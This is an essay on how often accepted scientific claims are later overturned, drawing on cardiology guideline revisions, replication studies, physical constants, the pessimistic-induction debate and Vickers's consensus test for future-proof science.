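A researcher can avoid favouring claims that are already in doubt by listing the claims a profession accepts at a given date and following all of them. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) did this for American heart medicine in *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*. A class I recommendation is the strongest kind and means doctors should carry out the treatment or procedure. The researchers compared 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 with their next versions.

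Of 619 such recommendations, the next version kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and left out 67 (10.8%), according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). Omissions are hard to interpret, because a committee may drop a recommendation that has become too obvious to print or one about a drug that nobody uses any more.

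Recommendations lasted much better when several trials supported them. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, reports that the next version of the guideline downgraded or reversed only 3.8% of these and dropped another 5.7%. *Opinion based guideline recommendations less likely to stand the test of time* (Shore and Bradley, 2014) reports that the odds of being downgraded, reversed or dropped were about three times as high for recommendations based on opinion (odds ratio 3.14). That raises the chance from 9.5% to roughly 25%. Recommendations based on a single trial or on observational data did about as badly.

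Following every recommendation removes one bias, but the 9.2% is still likely to be too low as an estimate of how many of them were wrong. A committee rarely reverses a recommendation without new evidence, so a false one that nobody has tested stays in the next version and isn't counted as reversed. The figure also covers only one revision, and a recommendation that lasts for decades will go through several.

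Thierry Poynard and colleagues covered a longer period in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002). They collected 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999, and judged which were still true in 2000. They classed 60% as true, 19% as obsolete and 21% as false. Conclusions from randomised trials survived no better over 20 years than those from other primary studies (85% and 87%), which is hard to reconcile with what Ioannidis found. This may be because observational findings about how a disease usually progresses are less likely to be overturned than observational findings that a drug prevents it.

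Accepted claims can also lose support without any new finding, when journals retract the trials behind them. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, a 2025 study, identified 218 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) whose results changed substantially when the researchers removed the retracted trials. It also found 157 clinical guidelines that had used the affected reviews. Some of that advice may still be right, because losing one piece of evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim false.

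### Replications in social science

The largest recent test outside medicine comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of social and behavioural research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated studies behind 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers were published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from economics to psychology. For every claim, the original researchers had reported finding an effect.

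A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers replicated. For another 40%, the replication found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and only 0.10 in the replications.

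There is no agreed definition of a successful replication, so the team applied thirteen and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication can fail by finding a larger effect than the original. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and checking whether an effect remains, so the original study's data help determine whether it counts as replicated.

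Tyner and colleagues warn that a failed replication does not show that the original claim was wrong. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance, its team may have made a mistake, or relevant circumstances may have changed. If a 2009 study measured reactions to Barack Obama as president, a team repeating it today has to choose between Obama, the current US president and the leader of the participants' own country, based on a guess about what the original claim covered.

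The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But original effects tend to be inflated because journals prefer significant results, so the risk of missing a real effect is higher than this figure implies. If the true correlation were 0.10, a replication with the median of 545 participants would find a significant effect only about 65% of the time.

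If half of 1,000 published claims described a real correlation of 0.10 and the other half were false, 325 of the 500 true claims would replicate and 175 would not. About 12 of the 500 false claims would seem to replicate by chance, and 488 would fail. So 175 of the 663 failed claims, or 26%, would be true. A failed replication should cut confidence in such a claim from 50% to about 26%, which is a serious loss but well short of a refutation.

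By the same calculation, a textbook fact is more reliable than a single finding. Half of the single findings are false, but 325 of the 337 that replicate (96%) are true, and a good textbook fact has usually passed many such tests. This assumes that the two studies do not share a flaw. If both use the same faulty questionnaire, the second adds much less evidence.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how the original data are analysed. In another part of the programme, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, choosing their own methods. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion.

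These results do not measure how much accepted social science is false, because the team sampled published positive results, many of which the field had never accepted. Practical limits also shaped the sample, since only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers had a completed replication. The team could not say whether the studies that were too costly to repeat would have replicated better or worse.

### Error bars in physics

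Physicists publish a measured constant with a margin of error, so later, more precise values can show whether the margin was wide enough. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made this comparison for the speed of light and several other constants. A published value counts as overturned here if the later value falls outside its stated margin. A margin of one standard deviation should miss the true value about a third of the time, but Henrion and Fischhoff found more misses, and larger ones, than the stated margins implied. They attributed this largely to systematic errors that the experimenters had overlooked or underestimated.

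The American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light twice. In 1929 he recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, with an error of 4. The modern value, 299,792.458, lies within that margin. In 1941, using newer measurements, he recommended 299,776, again with an error of 4. That value was too low by more than 16, over four times the stated error, which should happen less than once in a hundred cases. Because the stated error was the same both times, readers could not tell from it that the newer value was less accurate.

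Still, Birge's 1941 value for the speed of light was wrong by only about 55 parts in a million. He overstated how precisely he knew the speed, but his value was accurate enough for almost anyone who used it. A high rate of misses in physics is a reason to widen error bars, but not to expect that light will turn out to travel at half the accepted speed.

### The "half-life of facts"

Popular writing often sums up findings like these as a half-life, the time it takes for half the facts in a field to be superseded or shown to be false. The economist Fritz Machlup introduced the idea in 1962, and Samuel Arbesman's book *The Half-Life of Facts* popularised it in 2012. By one often-repeated estimate, the half-life of an engineering degree fell from 35 years in 1930 to about 10 years in 1960. When researchers polled psychologists about their own specialties, the average estimate was just over seven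 years.

These figures mostly describe professional training going out of date. What an engineer learned in 1950 about building radios with valves was soon of little use, but it was not false. Poynard and colleagues estimated a half-life of 45 years for the conclusions in their sample, but they judged nearly half of the conclusions that did not survive to be obsolete rather than false.

The larger problem is that a half-life depends on which facts are on the starting list. A list of last year's positive findings in psychology journals would shrink quickly, but one that also included "the heart pumps blood" and the other things every medical student learns would hardly shrink at all. There is no natural rule for how many such facts to include.

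The term "half-life" can also mislead because some claims are more likely to fall than others, whereas every atom of a radioactive substance has the same chance of decaying in the next year, however old it is. Suppose half the claims in a field are sound and will never fall, and the other half are fragile, with a half-life of five years. In the first five years, a quarter of all the claims fall. After 20 years, only about 6% of the survivors are fragile, so about 3% of the survivors fall in the next five years. The field as a whole never loses half its claims, so it has no half-life.

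In Poynard's results, about 86% of conclusions from primary studies survived for 20 years, but only 57% of those from meta-analyses did. A half-life of 45 years implies 73%, so the results do not follow a decay curve. An average over such different groups is a poor guide to any particular claim. A claim's age is also not enough to judge it by, because a claim becomes safer with time only if people keep testing it in ways that could show it is wrong.

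### Rates for an untested claim

The best source of a starting credence for an accepted claim that nobody has recently tested is a count that began with accepted claims of the same sort and followed all of them. The count of cardiology recommendations comes closest. Its rates can serve as a starting point for other strong medical guidelines, if the reader uses the rate that matches the evidence behind the claim and treats it as a probable underestimate.

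The 24% and 40% figures for established practices apply only to practices that researchers have already chosen to test in a trial. Applying them to medicine as a whole repeats Advisory Board's mistake. The SCORE figure works as a first estimate for a single positive finding from a similar journal that nobody has repeated, though the finding's details often allow a better forecast. None of these figures covers the fall of whole scientific theories, which raises a separate argument.

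| Type of claim | What the researchers counted | Result | Use for an untested accepted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cardiology recommendation | Downgraded or reversed in the next version | 9.2% | Yes, for similar guidelines; probably too low |
| The same, with several trials behind it | Downgraded or reversed in the next version | 3.8% | Yes, if the evidence is as strong |
| Conclusion about liver disease, 1945–1999 | Judged false by 2000 | 21% | Only as a rough guide, within similar fields |
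| Trial chosen for family doctors | Later evidence disagreed | 9% | Only for trials that have passed a similar selection |
| Highly cited clinical study claiming a benefit | Contradicted by later research | 16% | Only for a prominent new study; higher if not randomised |
| Established practice put to the test | Found no better than a lesser treatment | 24% or 40% | No |
| Single positive finding in social science | Failed to replicate on the usual criterion | 51% of papers | No; failure to replicate is also not falsehood |
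| Measured physical constant | Later value outside the stated error | More often than the error bars allowed | Only as a reason to widen the error bars |

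## Do past scientific errors show that today's theories are false?

Scientists have also abandoned whole theories, such as the nineteenth-century theory that light is a vibration in an invisible medium called the ether. Philosophers have concluded from such cases that a theory's success is poor evidence of its truth or, more strongly, that today's theories are probably false. The arguments for both conclusions are often called "pessimistic induction", but some replies to one don't answer the other.

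### Successful theories about things that do not exist

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe directly. The main argument for this view is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. If nothing like an electron existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that theories about electrons predict so well.

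Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with cases from history. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of phenomena and made predictions that came true. The ether theories of the 1830s and 1840s met this standard. They explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation, and Augustin Fresnel's version implied that the shadow of a circular disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which experimenters then found. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell remarked that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists no longer think it exists. They no longer believe in caloric either, a fluid that chemists and physicists from Lavoisier to Laplace identified with heat and used to explain how heat spreads and what it does in chemical reactions.

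Laudan listed twelve theories that were once successful but relied on things we now think don't exist. He also observed that a theory about real things can fail for a long time. In the eighteenth century, the atomic theory did so badly that most chemists abandoned it.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, sets out Laudan's reasoning in five steps:

1. Suppose that success is a reliable test of truth.
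2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they differ too much from today's.
4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable test of truth.

As Saatsi points out, the conclusion would hold even if all of today's theories were likely to be true. Accepting it removes one reason for believing current theories, but doesn't provide a reason for thinking them false.

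### From past theories to present ones

The broader argument does give such a reason. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, states its simplest form, which he traces to Hilary Putnam:

1. Most theories that scientists accepted in the past are false.
2. So, by induction, the theories they accept now are probably false.

This version undermines itself. People know that the ether theory is false only because they trust today's physics, and anyone who accepts the argument's conclusion should stop trusting that physics. A pessimist can avoid this problem by assuming, for the sake of argument, that most current theories are true. If they are, most past theories are false, and induction then suggests that most current theories are false too, which contradicts the assumption.

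Even in this form, the induction leaves out the evidence for any particular theory. Laudan's list includes the theory that an imbalance of four bodily fluids causes disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks whether anyone would put that theory on the same level as present-day medicine, and adds that looking for evidence would be pointless if past failures always outweighed it.

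In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) objects that past scientific errors are not strong inductive evidence that today's theories are false. In a strong induction, the evidence would have been different if the conclusion had been false. A witness's past lies are a reason to distrust her now, because an honest witness would have told a different story then. But past scientists would have made the same errors even if later theories were true. If Johannes Kepler was right that planets move in ellipses, astronomers before him would still have had the same data and proposed the same false theories.

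The pessimist's best answer is that a long run of failures shows that scientists are bad at finding the truth. Lipton replies that scientists work by proposing theories and discarding the ones that fail, so we should expect even a good method to produce a run of false theories at first. One could object that a good method would have reached the truth by now. Lipton says the core question is whether it would have, and he is right that the pessimist assumes an answer in making the induction.

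### Two alleged fallacies

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that Laudan's fifth step does not follow, because most of a reliable test's positive results can be false if what it tests for is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by supposing that every true theory is successful, that 5% of false theories are also successful, and that only one theory in 50 is true. Out of 1,000 theories, the 20 true ones succeed, and so do 49 of the 980 false ones. So 71% of the successful theories are false, although success is a good test. If half of today's theories are true, then 500 true theories and 25 false ones succeed, so 95% of the successful theories are true. Laudan's cases may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare.

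Saatsi defends Laudan against Lewis, whose calculation depends on the number of theories that are both false and unsuccessful. It is unclear which theories to count. They might include every proposal in every journal, or only those of eminent scientists. Lewis's realist must also claim that successful theories were rare in the past and are common today, which Saatsi finds incredible.

The same objection causes trouble for realists, whose argument from success to truth also depends on how common true theories are. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* recounts that Colin Howson raised it against them in 2000. Lewis is right that past failures do not determine the chance that a successful theory today is true, but neither does success alone. We would also need to know how common true theories are, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

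Marc Lange's 2002 objection is about turnover. In Saatsi's illustration, a new director joins a company board of ten and hears that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. All 240 changes may have involved the same seat, with the other nine directors serving throughout, so she can't conclude from the figure that most of the board will be gone within a year.

Theories could follow the same pattern. Suppose that nine fields have each kept one true theory throughout, while a tenth is on its twenty-fourth. Scientists have then accepted 33 theories and discarded 23 of them, or 70%, yet at any time at least nine of the ten accepted theories were true. Lange says that the pessimist needs a different premise, that at most times in the past most of the theories then accepted were false, which is harder to establish.

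Saatsi replies that Laudan made no claim about future replacements. He adds that if success is no guide to truth, a successful theory that has lasted is no more likely to be true than one that has not, unless someone shows that lasting is itself a sign of truth. This reply protects Laudan's argument, but to predict reversals, a system should still follow Lange's advice and track the claims accepted at one date, as in the count of cardiology recommendations.

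### Biased samples and the growth of science

Laudan picked his examples because they had succeeded and then failed, and they all date from before the twentieth century. In *The Pessimistic Induction*, Mizrahi (2012) argues that nobody can generalise from such a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gathered 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the 40, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%.

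Ruhmkorff answers that three of Mizrahi's four sources were not primarily historical. There is little reason for a dictionary of biology to list theories that biologists have dropped. The 72% also includes any false theories whose errors nobody has found yet.

Ludwig Fahrbach objected in 2011 that most science is recent. He found that the numbers of scientists and papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. At that rate, work more than 80 years old makes up only about 2.5% to 6% of the total, and the pessimist's examples come from this small early part. He doubts that anyone can find even one or two convincing cases of equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and later abandoned.

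Brad Wray replied in 2013 that people could have made Fahrbach's argument in 1950 about the science of 1890 to 1950, and in 1890 about the previous 60 years. When scientific work grows at a steady rate, most of it is always recent. A physicist using the argument in 1890 would have been confident that the ether theory would last.

The best objection to Wray is that he treats science at every date as equally far from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that, on his reasoning, Einstein's general relativity is as likely to be overturned as the ancient theory that crystal spheres carry the planets, although the evidence for it is far better. This objection is fair, but it has little to do with Fahrbach's figures. Scientists can publish more easily than they once could, and Florian Müller suggests that progress takes more work in an advanced field than in a new one. The number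 of papers is therefore a poor measure of how well a theory has been tested. Recent theories have also had less time to fail. A defender of a current theory has to show, from the evidence for that theory, that it has passed harder tests than its predecessors.

### Theories nobody has thought of

Ruhmkorff argues that past failures can be a reason for optimism. If the detective Hercule Poirot finds that his first five suspects all have alibis, each alibi makes it more likely that the next suspect did it. He does not infer that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, each false theory that scientists discard leaves fewer candidates.

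This works well only if the murderer is likely to be on the list. Suppose Poirot has 100 suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, and there is a 10% chance that the murderer is someone else. By Ruhmkorff's figures, calculated for an urn that may have lost a ball, that chance rises to 18% once Poirot has cleared 50 suspects, 53% after 90 and 92% after 99. The chance that the next suspect is guilty also rises, from 0.9% at the start to about 8% when only one is left. So a run of failures can make the next candidate more credible and also make it more likely that the right one was never on the list.

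Kyle Stanford, an American philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they had without conceiving of others that fitted the same evidence equally well and that later scientists adopted. He infers that today's theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

The orbit of Mercury shows how an incomplete list of possible explanations can mislead. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds of this shift per century (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree), but left about 43 unexplained. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was disturbing Mercury. This kind of explanation had recently succeeded, when astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 by asking what unseen planet could be disturbing Uranus. Nobody could then compare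 Le Verrier's suggestion with the curvature of space-time, which Einstein used to explain the discrepancy in 1915.

This problem affects any system that can only compare the hypotheses it already has. Suppose it has three, and there is a 40% chance that none of them is true. If one of them is true, the evidence gives the leading hypothesis a probability of 90%. Its overall probability is then only 54%. If the missing theory predicts the same results, further evidence might raise the 90% to 99% and leave the 40% unchanged. The system would give the leading hypothesis a higher probability without any new evidence about whether its list was complete. When someone thinks of a new theory, the usual Bayesian rule does not determine how much credence to give it, because the system has no earlier credence to update.

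Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's history shows, at most, that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives. It does not show that today's theories have alternatives, and the scientific community may notice what its members miss. He is right about what the history proves, but if scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, their not knowing of any is only weak evidence that none exist. Even one unconceived rival as plausible as the current theory would limit that theory's probability to at most 50%, and two would limit it to at most a third.

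The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that a theory no one has thought of yet is much less of a threat if it keeps most of the present one. The change would then be closer to a refinement than a reversal.

### The parts that survive

Selective realists build on this point. Stathis Psillos and Philip Kitcher argued in the 1990s that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory responsible for that success, and that later theories have kept those parts. For example, Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and physicists still use them, though they no longer believe in the ether.

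Caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, is a harder case because Pierre-Simon Laplace used it in a successful prediction of the speed of sound. Newton's value had been about 15% too low. Laplace saw that a sound wave heats the air it compresses, and that the heat has no time to escape. This makes the air springier, so the sound travels faster. Laplace's correction requires only that quick compression warms air, whether or not heat is a fluid. Psillos concludes that the prediction did not depend on caloric.

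Laudan had anticipated this kind of reply. Realists want a reason to believe a theory's deepest claims, such as the claim that an ether exists. If tests support only some parts of a theory, the theory may be highly successful even though its deepest claims are untested and false.

Stanford objects that selective realists judge old theories by present ones. They look at what has survived, call it true, and also credit it with the old theory's success. The two judgements are bound to agree because both come from current science. Psillos answers that historians can find the source of a theory's success without asking what survived. Einstein, for instance, could see that the law of attraction accounted for Newton's successes, and he made sure his own theory yielded that law as a special case.

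Psillos's answer shows that people can sometimes tell in advance which part of a theory is right, but Maxwell's remark about the ether shows that they can also get this badly wrong. Maxwell understood the theory of light as well as anyone alive, and he thought the evidence supported the ether itself.

In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai defends selective realism but concedes much of this. He imagines someone who believes that all swans are white and predicts that any swan she sees in the Italian town of Urbino will be white. The belief is false, because some Australian swans are black, but the prediction succeeds because it needs only the claim that the swans in Urbino are white. In this example, it is easy to see which part of the belief the prediction needed. In science, Alai says, it is generally "practically impossible" to tell whether a prediction needed the whole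 hypothesis and, if not, which part it needed. People learn that a hypothesis was not essential when later research refutes it. He concludes that we have some completely true beliefs but do not know which ones.

This is the most serious weakness of selective realism for a truth-recognition system, which has to decide what to accept before the later research is done. Knowing that some part of a theory will probably last helps little if the system cannot tell which part. It can still use the rule that a claim is at least as probable as any stronger claim that implies it. A physicist in 1850 could have trusted Fresnel's equations more than the ether without knowing what would replace the ether. But weaker claims explain less, and the rule gives no reason to stop weakening a hypothesis until only the prediction itself is left. Alai and Peter Vickers instead treat near-unanimous agreement among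 specialists as a sign that a claim will last.

### Doubt field by field

Ruhmkorff thinks pessimistic inductions can be sound if they are local, meaning that each covers one field or one method. The global version concludes that the methods of science lead mostly to false theories, but it relies on one of those methods, induction. A local version can avoid this problem by using methods that it does not call into question.

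Ruhmkorff uses the example of the highly cited clinical studies that Ioannidis reviewed, in which 14 of the 34 retested claims (41%) proved wrong or much too strong. He infers that other studies of the same kind will fail about as often, so readers should be less confident in such a study even before anyone has retested it.

This induction avoids several of the problems with the global one. Published studies are easier to count than theories, and citations give a rough measure of influence. Methods changed little over the years when the studies were published. The studies were also early findings on their questions, so they did not gain credibility from a long series of discarded answers. And Ioannidis identified likely causes of error, such as small samples, which readers can look for in a new study. However, the 41% overstates the rate of reversal because it includes claims that were merely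 exaggerated. Without those, the rate is 21%.

The conclusion applies only to studies like these. It casts no doubt on the germ theory of disease, or on a treatment that several large trials have since supported. Ruhmkorff also does not think that a pessimist could reach global doubt by repeating the exercise in every field. Anyone who measures the reliability of science must trust the methods used to do so, and therefore cannot consistently distrust other research that uses them in a similar way.

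If Ruhmkorff is right, a system deciding how much to doubt a claim should start from the record of similar claims, rather than doubt everything it accepts equally. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory about real things, there were at least six about things that do not exist. A system that applied this ratio to every successful theory would give each one a chance of about 14% or less of being true, and would have no reason to trust germ theory more than a theory that one laboratory proposed last year.

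"Similar" can be hard to define. A narrow group of claims resembles the one in question more closely but contains fewer cases. If the 34 retested studies were spread evenly across ten diseases, each disease would have only three or four, too few to estimate a rate. A system may have to use the broader group, which gives only a rough estimate.

There is no comparable count for the deepest theories, such as those of fundamental physics, and there may be too few of them for a count to be useful. For these theories, a system has to reserve some credence for explanations that nobody has thought of. How much is a matter of judgement, and should depend on how thoroughly people have searched for alternatives and how much they can observe directly. A physicist might reasonably give a 30% chance that dark matter is something nobody has yet proposed, but she has no reason to reserve as much for an unknown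 alternative to the circulation of the blood.

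## Can lasting claims be identified in advance?

Counts of past errors give a system a starting credence for a group of claims, but they do not pick out the individual claims that will last. Some claims do look safe; hardly anyone expects scientists to announce in fifty years that smoking does not cause cancer. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, calls a claim future-proof if scientists will not overturn it as long as science continues, and has proposed a test for recognising such claims. Other researchers have tried to forecast which findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study.

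### Vickers's test

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, sets two conditions for calling a claim future-proof. The scientists who work on the subject must form a large, diverse community spread over many countries, and at least 95% of them must be prepared to call the claim a scientific fact and mean it. In a shorter piece, *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he requires them to be willing to state the claim without caveats, and to call it an "established scientific fact" if prompted.

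Vickers deliberately leaves the evidence itself out of the test because, for most important claims, it is too extensive and too technical for any one person to master. Even a scientist who spent decades on it would see it from a single point of view. Vickers thinks that a large and varied community reaches this level of agreement only when the evidence is overwhelming, so agreement can stand in for an assessment that nobody could carry out alone. Alai reports a further reason, which is that science rewards people who find fault with accepted ideas, so if a claim were still open to doubt, well over 5% of specialists would doubt it.

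Vickers says that no scientific claim that met both conditions has ever been overturned. Instruments later provided an independent check on some of these claims. Geologists agreed that continents drift before anyone could observe the movement, which satellites now measure. Microscopes have confirmed the ring shape of the benzene molecule and the double helix of DNA, both of which scientists had already accepted. These cases are good evidence that near-unanimous agreement is more than fashion. Vickers extends the conclusion to claims that instruments may never be able to check, but the evidence there is weaker, because scientists who were right about the shape of a molecule could still be wrong about what matter is ultimately made of.

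He also chooses his claims carefully. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three reviewers of his book on the subject, he agrees that much about cancer is still unsettled. But "Smoking causes cancer" would remain true even if scientists changed their minds about how smoking does it. His 30 examples of established facts also include the claim that South America split from Africa between 120 and 160 million years ago, a range of 40 million years. A system can make any claim safer by stating it less precisely, just as a physicist of 1850 could have trusted Fresnel's equations more than the ether.

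A claim's vagueness is not enough to show that it will last. According to Alai, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1987 that frontier research is precise but mostly false, while the vaguer science in schoolbooks contains the true core of science. Alai objects that some of today's frontier research will last, and that scientists later rejected much of what past schoolbooks taught.

### Was classical physics a counterexample?

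In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of new discoveries ever displacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum mechanics soon transformed physics. If nearly all physicists of the time would have called those laws established facts, the laws seem to be a counterexample to Vickers's test.

Vickers replies that nineteenth-century physicists were not diverse enough. At least 99% were men, and he describes them as a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries.

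Vickers's test for lasting claims requires a diversity of perspectives, which he never defines, and he would need to argue that a nearly all-male community lacked it. In a review titled *Peter Vickers. Identifying Future-Proof Science*, Branch (2024) notes that Vickers himself expects this argument to look like a "cheap" way out, and agrees that it does. Vickers can make the test as strict as he likes, because he says only that claims that pass it will last. But Branch points out that the test becomes less interesting as it becomes stricter.

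Continental drift is a better argument for requiring diversity. From the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the idea, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A survey of American geologists alone might have found that nearly all of them believed something false. The useful difference was between national scientific cultures. It is much less obvious that a physics community with more women, or with members from more countries, would have doubted Newton in 1890.

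David Harker, one of the reviewers, raised a related worry about luck. He pointed out that the community that debated continental drift could easily have been different, and might then have met both conditions while agreeing on something false. Vickers answers that this has never happened. He adds that a more diverse community of nineteenth-century physicists might have been slower to use the word "fact", and cites research suggesting that men are less cautious than women in some ways. One of the studies is about overconfidence among stock market investors, which is weak evidence for how physicists would have judged the laws of motion.

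Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, another reviewer, suspected that the test was circular. To identify future-proof claims, we need to know which communities are diverse enough, but to judge whether a community is diverse enough, we need to know which of its claims are future-proof. Vickers replies that some claims can be confirmed without the test. For example, satellite measurements show that continents drift, whatever the make-up of the community that first agreed on it. Such cases give some idea of how much diversity is enough. This breaks the circle but does not yield a threshold that anyone could apply to a new case.

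Excluding classical physics also creates a problem that Vickers does not address. If scientific communities became diverse enough only recently, then few claims passed the test long ago, and most that have passed it have had only a few decades in which they could be overturned. Fahrbach's defence of current theories had the same weakness.

A perfect record can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Alai notes that Vickers lists 30 statements or bodies of knowledge that passed the test long ago. If 10% of the claims that pass were eventually overturned, the chance that 30 independent ones would all survive is 0.9^30, about 4%. At 2%, it is 0.98^30, about 55%. So 30 survivors are good evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but almost none against a rate of 2%. Many more than 30 claims have probably passed, and Vickers picked his 30 because they were clear examples of established facts. The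 record would be more convincing if someone listed every claim that had passed by a given date and then followed them all, as researchers did with the cardiology recommendations.

### Why should agreement track truth?

Philosophers still debate whether consensus is a reliable sign that a claim will last. María del Rosario Martínez-Ordaz and Dubián Cañas assess the prospects of this test in a 2025 essay on Vickers's book, according to Fábregas-Tejeda, the book review editor of the journal that published it. Alai is willing to grant that the test has worked so far but asks why. If scientists could reach 95% agreement for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a wish to fit in with colleagues, the test's past success would be a poor reason to expect it to keep working. He therefore asks which good reasons can produce such a consensus, and why bad ones could not.

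Scientists do face pressure to conform. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) complains of an "amyloid mafia" in Alzheimer's research, a group who hold that a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta causes the disease. It accuses such groups of pushing flimsy ideas and stifling diversity for decades. This does not contradict Vickers, because the open dispute about amyloid suggests that far fewer than 95% of specialists would call the theory an established fact. But if a dominant group discourages its rivals early enough, the people who would have kept agreement below 95% may never enter the field.

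Vickers accepts that the pressure on scientists to conform may be even stronger today than in the 1960s, when Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientific community can reach consensus for purely social reasons. According to Alai, Vickers does not fully explain why consensus is reliable and bases his case on the historical record.

Alai's own explanation relies on risky predictions. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams predicted Neptune's position to within one degree. A random guess would have had a 2 in 360, or 1 in 180, chance of coming that close. Alai concludes that the theory they used also had about a 1 in 180 chance of being false. A few successes of this kind could reasonably convince nearly all astronomers.

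But Howson's objection to realists implies that the conclusion depends on how common true theories are. If only 1% of the theories scientists try are true, about 35% of those that correctly make such a prediction will be false. Alai replies that scientists do not choose theories at random, because they have reliable ways of looking for true ones. That may be right, but a critic who doubts the consensus is likely to doubt those methods too. The objection matters less when the prediction is very precise. For the magnetism of the electron, Alai cites an estimate that a false theory would have had about a 1 in 20 million chance of matching the measured value so closely.

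The larger difficulty is that physicists have since replaced Newton's theory, which produced the Neptune prediction. Alai allows for this by requiring only that the parts of the theory needed for the prediction be true. A successful prediction can therefore explain why scientists agree that a theory contains some truth, but it does not justify the belief that the theory will last unchanged.

How scientists come to agree matters as much as how many do. Hawks, in *Consilience convergence and consensus*, discusses an editorial by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, who thinks the public mistakes scientific consensus for the result of an opinion poll. Thorp sees it as a process in which independent lines of inquiry lead to the same conclusion. Vickers's test does use a poll, and it works only to the extent that the poll reflects that process. If a thousand specialists all trust the same flawed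 measurements, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond those measurements. Anyone applying the test should also check how many separate kinds of evidence support the claim.

### An attempt to measure consensus

Vickers's test is usable only if someone can find out how many scientists agree. Coda Story reports that in an early pilot survey, Vickers asked academics about the colour of grass and started a debate over whether colour is a property of objects or an effect of light, which left the data nearly worthless.

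In June 2023, a larger team tested a more straightforward statement, that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to rate their agreement on a five-point scale. Nearly all the invitations came from a colleague at the scientist's own institution. The team received 6,807 responses, a rate of 33.9%, which is high for surveys of this kind.

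Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. One of the most secure claims in recent medicine had fallen short of 95%.

Physicists agreed about as often as everyone else (93.5%), so lack of expertise does not explain the result. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some scientists, influenced by Popper, think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One participant explained that a virus triggers the disease, but that lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it. Vickers and colleagues add that others may have been careless or enjoyed being contrary.

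Agreement depended heavily on wording. At Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed at first. When the team later used a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of the 143 people who replied agreed. The team suggests that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" may have lowered the earlier figure because it sounded awkward to Argentine scientists. Alternatively, they may have taken the survey as a test of philosophical subtlety, because many had studied some philosophy of science and the colleague who invited them had introduced herself as a philosopher.

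People who answered late were also less likely to agree. Halfway through the survey, after 4,505 responses, agreement was 95.2%. The final figure was 93.2%, so only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 respondents agreed. If the 13,278 scientists who never replied resembled these late responders, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91%. Whether the claim passes a 95% test could therefore depend on when the organisers close the survey.

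The team recommends using the result as a baseline. If about 93% agree on something as clear as the cause of COVID-19, a later survey with the same method and similar wording should not need a higher figure to count as showing a solid consensus. This is a sensible way to compare surveys, but it means the 95% in Vickers's test has no fixed meaning.

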